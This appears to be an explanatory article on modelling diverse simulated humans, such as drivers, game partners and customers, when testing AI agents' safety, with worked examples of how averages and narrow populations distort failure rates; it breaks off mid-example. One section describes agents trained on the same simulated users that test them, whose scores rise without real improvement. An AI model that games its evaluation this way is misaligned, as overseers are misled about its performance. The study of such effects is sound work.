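# Modeling diverse human counterparts when testing AI agents in simulation

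## What simulated people are for, and the ways real people differ

Many AI agents work among people. A driving system shares the road with human drivers, a game-playing agent may have a human teammate, and a customer-service agent has to deal with whoever writes in. Developers do much of their testing of such agents in simulation, where programs called simulated counterparts play the people who interact with the agent. The agent under test is the system whose safety the simulation should measure, but the result also depends on the counterparts. A driving system with a clean record among patient, attentive drivers may still crash among ordinary ones. Developers therefore have to decide how much heterogeneity to build into the simulation, meaning differences in behaviour between people, and in one person from one moment to the next.

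The most obvious reason to simulate people is cost. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Lost in Simulation* that using a language model as the customer spares developers the expense and organisation of a human study. Tests with real drivers can also be dangerous. It would be wrong to have someone swerve in front of a prototype on a public motorway, and *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) gives the difficulty of testing safety-critical situations in the real world as a reason to simulate them. A simulated scene can also be repeated with only the agent changed, which is impossible in real traffic. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tried human partners and found so much noise and variation between people that only huge samples would have given a clear signal. They add that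 a user study of any reasonable size will miss the rare behaviour that a large user base eventually produces.

### Three scenes

Suppose an automated vehicle has to merge from a motorway ramp in front of a human driver. She may slow down, hold her speed or close the gap, deciding as she watches what the vehicle does. Traffic simulators often represent her with a car-following model, a formula that calculates a driver's acceleration from her speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed.

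The second scene is a kitchen in Overcooked, a cooperative video game that researchers have adapted for experiments. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and serve it. An AI plays one chef and a human plays the other, and both earn the same points for each soup. The kitchen is cramped, so a player who stands in the wrong place with a plate can hold everything up.

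In the third, a customer asks a language-model agent for a refund. The agent has to find the order, check the shop's policy and make the right change in a database. A user simulator, which is a language model that plays the human, writes the customer's messages. The benchmark tau-bench works this way.

### Replay and closed-loop simulation

The easiest way to put realistic people into a simulation is to record real ones and play the recording back. Replay keeps all the variety of the people recorded, but they can no longer respond to what happens. A recorded driver braked or didn't because of what the car in front of her did that day, and she will do the same in the simulation even when the car in front does something else. Similarly, a recorded customer's second message answers the original agent's question, even if the new agent asked something different.

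In a closed-loop simulation, the counterpart and the agent under test react to each other at every step. Driving researchers use the term more loosely. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark built on 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities, with three kinds of test. In the open-loop test, the vehicle stays on its recorded path whatever the driving system proposes, and the score is based on how close the proposal came to the human driver's path. In the non-reactive closed-loop test, the system steers the vehicle, but everyone else follows the recording. The surrounding cars respond only in the reactive test. *DriveE2E* (2025) has "closed-loop benchmark" in its title although its other road users are all replayed, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether anyone in the scene could react.

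The choice between replay and reactive traffic can change a result a great deal. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving systems in the same scenes under both, for 656 paired episodes in all. Under replay, 195 episodes ended in a collision that was not the driving system's fault, compared with 9 under reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end crashes that a human driver would have been unlikely to cause, in which a recorded car drove into a test vehicle that was no longer where the original vehicle had been. Collisions that were the system's own fault rose from 113 under replay to 139 under reactive traffic, a difference that chance could explain.

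The 9 also needs careful interpretation. In the reactive runs, each car kept to its recorded path until something blocked it, then braked according to a car-following model. Such a driver notices every obstacle and seldom hits anything, unlike real people, who do run into the car ahead. The design of the traffic must therefore account for part of the fall. Li and colleagues state that they have not tested whether their traffic matches real driving.

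*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replay for testing, on the grounds that a poor score in a reactive test could come from a poor model of the other drivers. That is a reasonable way to isolate one component, but it can't show what happens when people respond. Even in nuPlan's reactive test, only cars react. Pedestrians and cyclists are replayed because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour often uncooperative and hard to model, so the most exposed people in the scene can't move out of the way.

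### How people differ

Once counterparts can react, somebody has to decide how. The table sorts the differences that matter, with an everyday example from each scene.

| Difference | Merging | Sharing a kitchen | Asking for a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable habits | One driver always follows closely, another hangs back | One player circles the kitchen clockwise, another the other way | One customer gives the order number at once, another begins with the story |
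| Change within one person | The driver tires, or glances at a phone | The player stops to think, or leaves the keyboard | The customer loses patience at the third question |
| Skill | A learner misjudges the speed of the merging car | A beginner does not know the recipe | The customer cannot find the order number |
| Goals | One driver is late, another is in no hurry | A player wants to make tomato soup though onion soup is quicker | One customer wants the money, another an exchange |
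| Social group | Local custom decides who gives way | Children cooperate differently from adults | Customers write in different dialects |
| Reaction to the agent itself | Drivers cut in closer in front of a self-driving car | The player takes over serving and leaves the onions to the AI | The customer writes more curtly to a chatbot |

Stable habits account for much of the difference between people. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 people drove a virtual motorway, most of them four times. Differences between drivers made up 52 to 77% of the variance in the main outcomes, yet studies of mixed traffic commonly use one calibrated driver for everybody. The true spread is probably wider, since the participants were recruited through an email to university students and none was over 45. Overcooked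 players also have habits, which researchers call conventions, though no player in the user study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) followed a single convention perfectly.

How much people change from moment to moment is harder to determine. *Offline reconstruction of missing vehicle trajectory data from 3D LIDAR* (2017) cites a study that traced more of the error in fitted car-following models to variation within drivers than to variation between them. This finding and that of Chen and colleagues can both hold because they measure different things. An outcome such as the share of time spent at short gaps averages over minutes of driving, so a two-second lapse barely changes it, but every lapse adds to the error of a model that has to reproduce the drive second by second. Lapses may matter more for safety, because a driver with an excellent average can still look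 down at the wrong moment. Behavior can also drift more slowly. Chen and colleagues allowed for the order of the drives, since people may tire over a session, or speed up and follow more closely.

Skill varies widely even in a small sample. Among the students in the experiment in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), 70 had never played Overcooked and 7 considered themselves experts. Differences in goals are easy to mistake for differences in skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who wants to cook tomato soup, which takes many extra moves, and an AI partner that spoils the plan because all its training partners made onion soup. To the AI, a player carrying tomatoes could be a beginner who needs help or someone making tomato soup on purpose. The AI should respond differently to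 each, and a simulation that varies only skill won't test whether it does.

The evidence on social groups is uneven. Seshadri and colleagues asked people in four countries to carry out tau-bench shopping tasks with the same agent. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after they accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. The study did not count harms. In traffic, place can matter as much as background. Karnchanachari and colleagues recorded a local custom in Pittsburgh of giving precedence to left turns, which a simulated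 driver fitted to Boston would not follow. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites research that found differences in cooperation between children and adults, and between people in the eastern United States and in Peruvian communities.

People may react differently to an agent than to other people, and recordings of people among people cannot show this. In Waymo's road data, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of the company's self-driving car and 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers, and a similar difference remained when they compared only cases with similar speeds. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they expect to give way, or they may trust its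 brakes. However, gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%), so it would be too simple to say that people drive more dangerously around it. The trajectories also don't show whether drivers knew what kind of car it was, which can matter. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which drivers changed their following behaviour only when they could recognise the automated vehicle by sight.

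People can behave differently simply because they believe they are dealing with an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams did worse with a teammate they took for an AI, although it was controlled by a human expert. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites Chugunova and Sele's review of 138 papers, which found that people responded less emotionally and cooperated less when they faced machines. For customer service, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used a language model to rate messages to human agents and to chatbots. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, but were about equally informative. A user simulator modelled on transcripts between customers and human staff would therefore be more polite and grammatical than real chatbot users.

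The reaction also changes with practice. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, had 23 people play 20 rounds of Overcooked with an AI, and the humans gradually took on more of the serving. The human-AI pairs' scores hardly changed, while pairs of humans steadily improved. The demonstration was small, but it suggests that a simulated counterpart fitted to people's first round would no longer match them by their twentieth.

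### Too alike, or too good

Two faults in simulated people are often mistaken for one. A homogeneous population has too little spread, so everyone in it behaves in much the same way. A population of idealized counterparts has the wrong average, even if it is varied, because they are more attentive, cooperative, clear or skilled than real people.

Suppose a merge goes wrong whenever the driver behind takes more than 2 seconds to react, and real reaction times follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4. About 23 in 1,000 real drivers would then react too slowly. If every simulated driver reacts in exactly 1.2 seconds, none of them is too slow. If the simulated drivers have the correct spread but an average of 0.8 seconds, about 1 in 1,000 is too slow. Both simulations make the merge look safer than it is, but the first needs variation between drivers and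 the second needs a higher average. Adding more variation to the second would leave its average wrong.

User simulators tend to be too cooperative and too uniform in style. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on tau-bench and found both faults. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), the simulated users were always polite, while the human users varied in style. Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, creates a similar problem in Overcooked, because the copy is skilled and does exactly what the agent would do in its place. The agent that McDonald and Gonzalez trained served about 7.5 dishes a round with its own copy and substantially fewer with people.

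### Harm and score

Many experiments on simulated people report only performance measures, which track how well the task went, in points or tasks completed. They don't report safety measures, which count harm or events close to it, such as a crash, a harmful action, or an emergency that the agent missed.

The two can rank systems in opposite orders even when a score takes crashes into account. The nuPlan score for a scenario is a weighted average of four marks (safe distance in time, with weight 5; progress, 5; keeping to the speed limit, 4; and comfort, 2), multiplied by factors that can drop to zero, for instance after a collision that was the system's fault. A cautious system that never crashes and always gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for the rest scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 0.94. A brisker system that gets full marks in 95 scenarios out of 100, but crashes and scores zero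 in the other five, averages 0.95 and ranks higher.

Knott and colleagues objected to judging Overcooked agents by their average score because it hides rare failures. They wrote tests for particular partners, such as one who stubbornly insists on delivering the soup and one who has stopped moving. No agent trained by deep reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a neural network, passed more than 65% of the tests. That is good evidence that such agents cope badly with unfamiliar people. It doesn't show whether they would hurt anyone in a task where that was possible, since Overcooked scores don't measure anything like injury.

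Tau-bench counts a task as a success if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the required information. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund gets the same score, zero, as one that cancels the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues found this score largely unrelated to how people rated the quality of the service.

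## How leaving out human differences distorts a safety estimate

A safety test usually ends in a failure rate, such as the share of merges that end in a collision. To see how that rate depends on the people the agent meets, let t stand for a counterpart type, which is one setting of the traits that make simulated people differ, for instance a reaction time of 1.2 seconds and a habit of following 2 seconds behind. The agent fails with people of type t at a rate r(t), and a share p(t) of its encounters are with such people. Its true failure rate F is the average of r(t) over all types, with each type weighted by its share:

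F = Σ p(t) × r(t)

If everyone in the simulation is average, the test measures r(t̄) instead, the failure rate with the average type t̄. Whether that is close to F depends on the shape of r. Suppose each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds one crash per 1,000 encounters. A driver 0.2 seconds slower than average then has two more crashes per 1,000 encounters than the average driver, and one 0.2 seconds faster has two fewer, so the pair's mean rate equals the average driver's. Now suppose each extra tenth doubles the crash rate. The slower driver crashes four times as often as the average driver and the faster one a quarter as often, so the pair's mean rate is 2.125 times the average driver's. The doubling is invented, but *A Car-Following Model Relating Reaction Times and Temporal Headways to Accident Frequency* shows mathematically that adding a fixed amount to drivers' mean reaction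 time multiplies the probability of a collision.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. If r curves upwards, so that each step costs more than the one before, F is at least as large as r(t̄). If r flattens out, F is at most r(t̄). For a smooth curve and a small spread, the size of the error follows from

F ≈ r(t̄) + ½ r″(t̄) σ²

where r″ is the curvature of r and σ² the variance of the trait. Doubling the spread between people therefore roughly quadruples the error. Biologists have the same problem with temperature. *Performance in a variable world*, which calls it the fallacy of the average, describes an organism whose body is at 21°C by night and 31°C by day, and whose average performance is worse than its performance at a steady 26°C would be.

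Many failures happen when a human trait crosses a threshold, as in the merge that went wrong whenever the driver behind took more than 2 seconds to react. If a simulation includes only the average person, its failure rate in such a case is either 0 or 100%. It underestimates the risk if the average person is on the safe side of the threshold and overestimates it otherwise. Underestimating the risk is probably the more common error, since developers build agents to work with ordinary people and most of the remaining failures involve unusual ones.

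Some human differences can't be meaningfully averaged. If one Overcooked player circles the kitchen clockwise and another counterclockwise, averaging their movements gives a player who stands still. A tester who simulates only one kind of player therefore has to choose a direction, and the error in the safety estimate depends on whether the agent copes better with that direction than with the other.

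A simulation can also match people's average behavior but vary less than people do. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona". In a game where players choose a number, GPT-4 picked the answers most popular with people (33, 50 and 66) but picked other answers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 social simulations that used language models. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked the variance, and most of those that did found less variance than among people. These were not safety tests, but a safety tester who checked only averages would likewise not notice that the difficult people were missing.

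Matching everyday behaviour well may not be enough, because most of F can come from cases where p(t) is very small but r(t) is high. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) therefore requires simulated traffic to match real traffic in both how drivers ordinarily behave and how often dangerous events occur. Standard car-following and lane-changing models fail the second requirement. The paper's predecessor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), points out that they are designed for crash-free situations, so realistic dangerous events have to come from added human error.

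### A braking example

Suppose an automated car on a motorway brakes to a stop, and the driver behind, travelling at the same speed, brakes equally hard. She covers some ground before she reacts, but then needs the same distance to stop as the car in front. She therefore hits it only if her reaction time is longer than the time gap (the number of seconds she was following behind), whatever the two cars' shared speed and braking strength.

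The numbers in this example are illustrative. The average driver leaves a gap of 1.7 seconds and reacts in 1.0, so she always stops in time, with 0.7 seconds of travel to spare. Suppose instead that gap and reaction time vary independently along bell curves, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3 seconds. The margin between them then has a mean of 0.7 seconds and a variance of 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34, which is a standard deviation of 0.58. A margin of zero is 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so about 11.5% of drivers fail to stop in time. If gap and reaction time have a correlation ρ, the variance becomes 0.34 − 0.3ρ.

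| Drivers behind the agent | Hard stops that end in a crash |
|---|---|
| Everyone average | 0% |
| Gap and reaction time vary independently | 11.5% |
| Slow reactors tend to follow more closely (ρ = −0.5) | 15.9% |
| Slow reactors tend to hang back (ρ = +0.5) | 5.4% |

Simulating only the average driver can also overstate the crash risk in the same model. In dense traffic with an average gap of 0.9 seconds, the average driver crashes every time, but only about 57% of drivers crash when they vary with the same independent spreads as before.

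The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of three, although the spread of gaps is exactly the same in both, as is the spread of reaction times. A developer who measures each trait carefully but draws them independently can therefore still get a very inaccurate estimate. The limited evidence suggests that the correlation is positive in ordinary driving. *Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models* describes an experiment in which drivers chose how long to go without seeing the road. Those with longer gaps accepted longer periods without sight, and the same pattern appeared within individual drivers from one moment to the next. *Real-Time Estimation of the Distribution of Brake Response Times* (2014) likewise reports that mean braking response times rise with the gap. But even if the overall correlation is positive, a small group, such as drunk drivers, may follow closely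 and also react slowly, and those drivers could account for many of the crashes.

The bell curve is another simplification. According to the same 2014 paper, nearly every study of reaction times has found a distribution with a longer tail on the slow side, often close to a lognormal curve. Replacing the bell curve with a lognormal of the same mean and spread hardly changes the 11.5%, but it greatly changes the estimate for careful drivers. At a fixed gap of 2.2 seconds, the bell curve gives about 3 crashes in 100,000 hard stops, and the lognormal gives about 230.

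Real crashes support the basic mechanism but not the percentages. *Analysis of rear-end events on congested freeways by using video-recorded shock waves* (2016) used video of 41 waves of braking that travelled back through traffic on a Minneapolis motorway. Five waves ended in a rear-end crash, and in the two crashes examined in detail, drivers whose reaction time exceeded their gap played a key role. Yet many drivers in such waves leave less time than they need to react, according to a University of Minnesota article about the same research, *What’s really behind rear-end highway crashes?* Those who didn't crash must have stopped in less distance than the car ahead, which the example rules out by assuming equal braking. They also used up stopping distance that the next driver needed, so the crash could happen several cars further back, where a simulation with only one car behind the agent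 would miss it.

Reaction time also isn't really a fixed trait. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) studied real rear-end emergencies in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* and concluded that the braking response depends on how the situation develops. A driver closing fast on a stopped car responds differently than she would if the car ahead were slowing gently. So t should describe how a person responds to a situation, and a single number of seconds is a crude substitute for that.

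Even so, the example shows that simulating only average drivers can hide the benefit of gentler braking. Suppose that at 30 metres per second the agent brakes at 5 metres per second squared, while the drivers behind can brake at 6. This gives each of them an extra half-second, and with independent spreads the crash rate falls from 11.5% to about 2%. With average drivers, the rate is zero whether or not the agent brakes more gently.

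The choice of simulated driver matters more when the outcome depends more on the human. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (Bärgman, Åkerberg Boda and Dozza, 2017) re-simulated 34 recorded rear-end crashes with safety systems added. The share of crashes that a collision warning prevented varied greatly with the kind of driver model, because a warning works only if the driver responds. For automatic emergency braking, which needs no response, the choice of model made little difference.

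### When two agents change places

Testing only with cooperative users can make the less safe of two agents look safer, because the resulting error may differ between them. Suppose agent A fails with 1% of cooperative users and 20% of uncooperative ones, while agent B fails with 2% and 5%. If one user in ten is uncooperative, A's true failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and B's is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% = 2.3%. B is safer, but a test with only cooperative users would show A failing half as often as B. More runs with the same users would not correct this ranking and would make the tester more confident in it.

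The two agents are equally safe when one user in sixteen is uncooperative. Below that share, A is the safer choice, so a tester who adds uncooperative users to the test also needs a reasonable estimate of how common they are.

Chat assistants have shown a similar effect, although the study measured quality rather than harm. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of one assistant, each with a different user simulator, and had language models score the conversations. One simulator was a language model with a plain instruction to act as a user. Another was also given a persona, such as an impatient person. When the plain simulator played the user in the test, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained with personas scored 87.6. The order reversed when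 the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had written to chatbots. This model withholds information and is often ambiguous, and with it the first assistant scored 72.9 and the second 80.3.

### Training on the people in the test

The first of those assistants had an advantage in the plain test because it had trained with the same simulated user that tested it. Training raised its score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people work on writing tasks with pairs of assistants, choosing the better response at each turn. People preferred this assistant to the untrained original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original.

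Narrow counterparts do more damage when they are used for both training and testing. An untrained agent hasn't adapted to the simulated users, so its score with them may be a fair guide to how it would do with similar people. Training then rewards whatever works with those users, including tricks that depend on their habits, and the score rises fastest where it is the poorest guide to how the agent would do with anyone else. Suh and colleagues also found that, with the fine-tuned simulator as the user, an assistant trained on role-played users fell further behind at each turn, so a test of one or two messages would have missed most of the difference.

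Developers can produce the same effect by hand. If they repeatedly test a driving system with the same simulated drivers and fix each fault they find, its crash rate with those drivers will eventually approach zero. The fixes may also help with other people, but only a test with counterparts that the developers didn't use for tuning can establish that.

### A good average and a harmed minority

Even if a simulation includes everybody in the right proportions, so that F is correct, F can still be a poor basis for a decision. Suppose one agent fails with 25% of users in a group that makes up 2% of the population, and with 0.5% of everyone else. Its average failure rate is just under 1%, so it ranks above an agent that fails with 1.2% of users in both groups. Many people would still choose the second agent, because the first exposes the small group to a one-in-four chance of failure. If the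 simulation omits that group, the first agent's rate drops to 0.5% and its advantage looks even larger.

In the shopping tests by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with American participants overall, which doesn't describe either of the two dialect groups well. The groups differed in task success, not harm, but an average can hide a difference in either. To see such a difference, a developer has to report r(t) for each group as well as the average.

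### People who repair, and people who adapt

People often compensate when an agent makes a situation more dangerous. In *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, a driving-simulator study, drivers lost sight of the road for 2 seconds as the car ahead began to slow. They braked later but harder, and the smallest gap to the car ahead hardly changed. A simulated driver who always brakes with the same force would have come much closer, or crashed, and the tester would have blamed the agent for a danger that people can manage. However, the participants knew they had to brake as soon as they could see again, which someone looking up from a phone does not.

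Waymo faced this problem when it simulated what its cars would have done if a safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) warns that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened on the road, and suggests giving each event a probability that reflects the range of ways people could have responded. This applies the averaging formula to a single event, since the analyst asks what share of drivers would have braked in time rather than whether the other driver would have.

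Adaptation is different because people change their behaviour before anything goes wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Reddy and colleagues in which drivers seem to have followed an automated vehicle more closely than a human-driven one. If everyone in the braking example followed the agent 0.3 seconds more closely, the crash rate with independent spreads would rise from 11.5% to about 25%. People may also adapt in the safer direction. Chen and colleagues' own participants kept gaps below 1.5 seconds for 28.3% of the time they spent behind cars and 13.2% of the time they spent behind automated trucks. The trucks' size may explain this difference just as well as their automation does.

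In conversation, a missing reaction can make the safety estimate too high or too low. A real customer who sees the agent open the wrong order will often object, giving it a chance to recover. A simulated customer who goes along with the mistake turns a small slip into a failure. But simulated customers may also patiently try another route where a real one would lose her temper or leave. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, playing the customer, changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people, and that simulators used less accusatory language. They counted words and phrases over whole conversations, so the figures don't show how either group responded to a particular mistake. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which suggests that on balance the simulators made its work easier, although task success doesn't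 directly measure harm.

A simulation can underestimate an agent on some tasks in a benchmark and overestimate it on others. Seshadri and colleagues grouped shopping tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. In tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. In tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with 39.0%. Chance could explain part of the first difference, since the agent would succeed on a sixth attempt at some tasks it had failed five times, but it is a poor explanation for the second. A developer who corrected success rates by a fixed number of points would therefore make one of the two estimates worse.

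## Deciding which people to simulate and how many runs each needs

The averaging formula needs a list of counterpart types and the share of each. People differ in more ways than any simulation can include, so the developer has to decide which differences to keep. Starting from a particular harm and keeping the differences that affect it gives a shorter list than starting from personality tests or census categories, which offer no obvious place to stop, because most human differences have little effect on any one harm.

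### From a harm to a list of traits

Safety engineers often work backwards in this way. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI, the analyst names the losses to prevent, then the states of the system that could lead to them, then the actions that could bring those states about, and finally the circumstances behind those actions. A version for simulated people has five steps:

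1. Name the harm precisely enough for a program to count it.
2. List the human actions that make it more likely.
3. List the traits that make people more or less likely to act that way.
4. Find data on how common each trait is and which traits go together.
5. Run a sensitivity check and drop the traits that don't affect the harm.

The table applies the steps to a driving system and a refund agent. The results in the last row are invented.

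| Step | Merging in front of a human driver | Handling a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A collision with the car behind | The agent cancels or refunds the wrong order |
| Human actions | The driver closes the gap, brakes late or doesn't brake | The customer gives the wrong order number, or says yes without reading |
| Traits | Usual gap, reaction time, attention, willingness to give way | Patience, knowledge of the account, clarity, care in reading |
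| Data | Road recordings for gaps, crash studies for lapses of attention | Support transcripts, and records of orders that staff had to restore |
| Sensitivity check | Preferred cruising speed changes journey times but not collisions, so it goes | Politeness changes the tone but not which order the agent cancels, so it goes |

The harm a software agent can do is harder to define than a collision. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), Shang, Androna and colleagues vary six things that make an agent's action more or less risky: how harmful it is in itself, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, how much else depends on what it changes, whether anyone can review it first, and whether anyone can undo it. When they rewrote scenarios so that nobody could check the action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases in which a model had acted safely became unsafe, according to a panel of language-model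 judges. A customer who approves everything without reading removes much of the same protection, so the refund test should include some customers like this.

For the second step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) covers whether harm could follow if an action doesn't happen, is the wrong one, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. The same checks work for people. A driver may fail to brake, accelerate instead, brake too late or release the brake too soon. With these checks, a developer who would otherwise think only of rude customers can also identify people who cause trouble by doing nothing, such as a customer who watches the agent open the wrong order and doesn't object.

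Earlier research can suggest which traits to vary. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) varied only extraversion and agreeableness in its simulated people, because a previous study had found that these strongly affected negotiation style and trust. Setting each trait high or low gave four types of person, and the researchers held occupation, name and gender constant. This keeps the number of types small, but traits that strongly affect negotiation may have no effect on harm, and those held constant may matter in other tests. Seshadri and colleagues' findings, for instance, are a reason to add dialect to the refund agent's list.

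Intuition is a poor guide to how common a dangerous trait is. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports on a study of more than 900 recorded crashes. Driving well above the speed limit made a crash about 13 times as likely. Applying makeup and following too closely, which people had thought dangerous, were rare or absent in the crashes. It still isn't safe to drop following distance from a merging test, because nearly all drivers in 2016 were following other humans rather than AI agents.

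The shares also have to match the population the agent will serve. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weighted its survey to match adults who use AI, rather than all adults, because use rises with education and falls with age. The refund agent's population is even narrower because it includes only people who contact this shop about a refund, many of whom are already annoyed.

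Figures for single traits are easier to find than figures for combinations of traits. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) set the size of each group of simulated people by multiplying the shares for sex, education and age, which treats the three as independent. Suppose 20% of a shop's customers are over 65 and 20% find its website confusing. Multiplying puts 4% in both groups, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%. The braking example showed how much such a mistake can change a crash rate.

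### Dropping traits that don't matter

The simplest sensitivity check changes one trait at a time and holds the others constant. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) uses this method because it is easy to interpret, but warns that on its own it misses joint effects. The average driver in the braking example followed at a gap of 1.7 seconds and reacted in 1.0 seconds. She still stops in time if only her gap shrinks to 1.1 seconds or only her reaction time rises to 1.6 seconds, but she crashes if both change. A developer who varied one trait at a time would see no crashes and might drop both traits.

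The same paper also uses Sobol indices, which divide the variation in an outcome into parts due to each trait alone and parts due to combinations of traits. Suppose a tenth of drivers follow closely, a tenth react late, the two traits are independent, and only drivers who do both crash. Each trait alone then accounts for about 9% of the variance in crashes, and the combination accounts for the other 82%. Estimating these indices takes many more runs, because the tester has to vary all the traits together.

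*Probabilistic Safety Analysis using Traffic Microscopic Simulation* (2018) used a traffic simulator with 101 parameters for driver behaviour and, after a sensitivity analysis, calibrated only 11. Such an analysis has to measure how each trait affects the harm itself, or something close to it, because a trait can affect who crashes without changing average speed. The results also apply only to the agent tested. A new version of the refund agent may handle impatience well but start to fail with people who change their minds, so the developer may need to restore a trait they dropped last year.

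### Representative and stress populations

In a representative population, each type of person appears as often as in reality, or the tester knows how far its share differs and corrects for it. Only such a population can support a claim like "this agent does harm in 1.2% of conversations". A stress population consists of people the tester chose because they are difficult. It can show that a failure exists, and often what causes it, but the failure rate depends on which people the tester chose.

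*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* proposes one test close to each kind, and Part II applies both to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. For the first test, Liu, Wang and colleagues built cases for 14 driving skills and rated each case by how hard the car would have to brake. For example, they used 11,701 cut-ins from real driving data to set up the cut-in cases. They left out cases that needed almost no braking or in which no car could have avoided a crash, and sampled the hardest remaining cases most densely. Autoware failed 8 of the 14 skills. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, 79% of cases ended in a collision.

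The test left out the easiest crossings and made hard ones much more common than they are on a real street, so its result doesn't mean that the system hits four out of five pedestrians who cross there. To measure how often the system crashes, Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic that they had matched to real traffic. They estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers, which is a good reason not to deploy the system. Developers can learn what to fix from the harder test, but not from this rate. Both tests pointed to the same weakness at roundabouts, where the system had right of way and didn't slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path.

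A small stress test does not give a reliable estimate of how often an agent fails. In *AgentWorld*, a framework for testing agents with simulated personalities, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) suggest stress-testing an agent by skewing the population towards impatient users. In their experiment with a customer-support agent, the pass rate on one task was 100% with some personalities and 50% with others. The experiment had only 19 simulations across five tasks and four personalities, so the 50% is based on very few conversations. It also measures whether the agent completed the task, not whether it did harm. The lower pass rate is a reason to repeat that task with more simulated users who have those personalities.

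An agent that passes every run with a representative population may still fail with rare types of people. A type that makes up one encounter in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 1,000 random runs. Even if it appears once or twice, the agent may succeed by luck.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long records of real conversations with AI, deals with both problems by keeping two samples. One reflects ordinary traffic and contains only 40 messages that need memory of a much earlier conversation. The other consists of 364 such messages that the researchers searched for. They use only the first sample to calculate rates for ordinary traffic. They report comparisons on messages that need memory separately for each sample, and never pool the two to calculate a rate.

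Testers can pool results when they know how much more likely each case was to enter the sample. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Only 11.5% of skills came with executable scripts, but the researchers made these 40% of their sample to have enough to study. In the raw sample, 38.7% of skills had a vulnerability. Weighting each type by its true share lowered this to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated scan found in the whole collection. Testers can weight results from simulated people in the same way if those people come from known groups. A counterpart that an automated search built to make the agent fail has no known share, so its failures cannot be weighted to estimate a failure rate.

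### Dividing the runs between groups

Suppose that 80% of the refund agent's users are cooperative, 15% are impatient and 5% are confused, and that it takes a harmful action with 0.5%, 2% and 10% of them respectively. Its true rate of harm is

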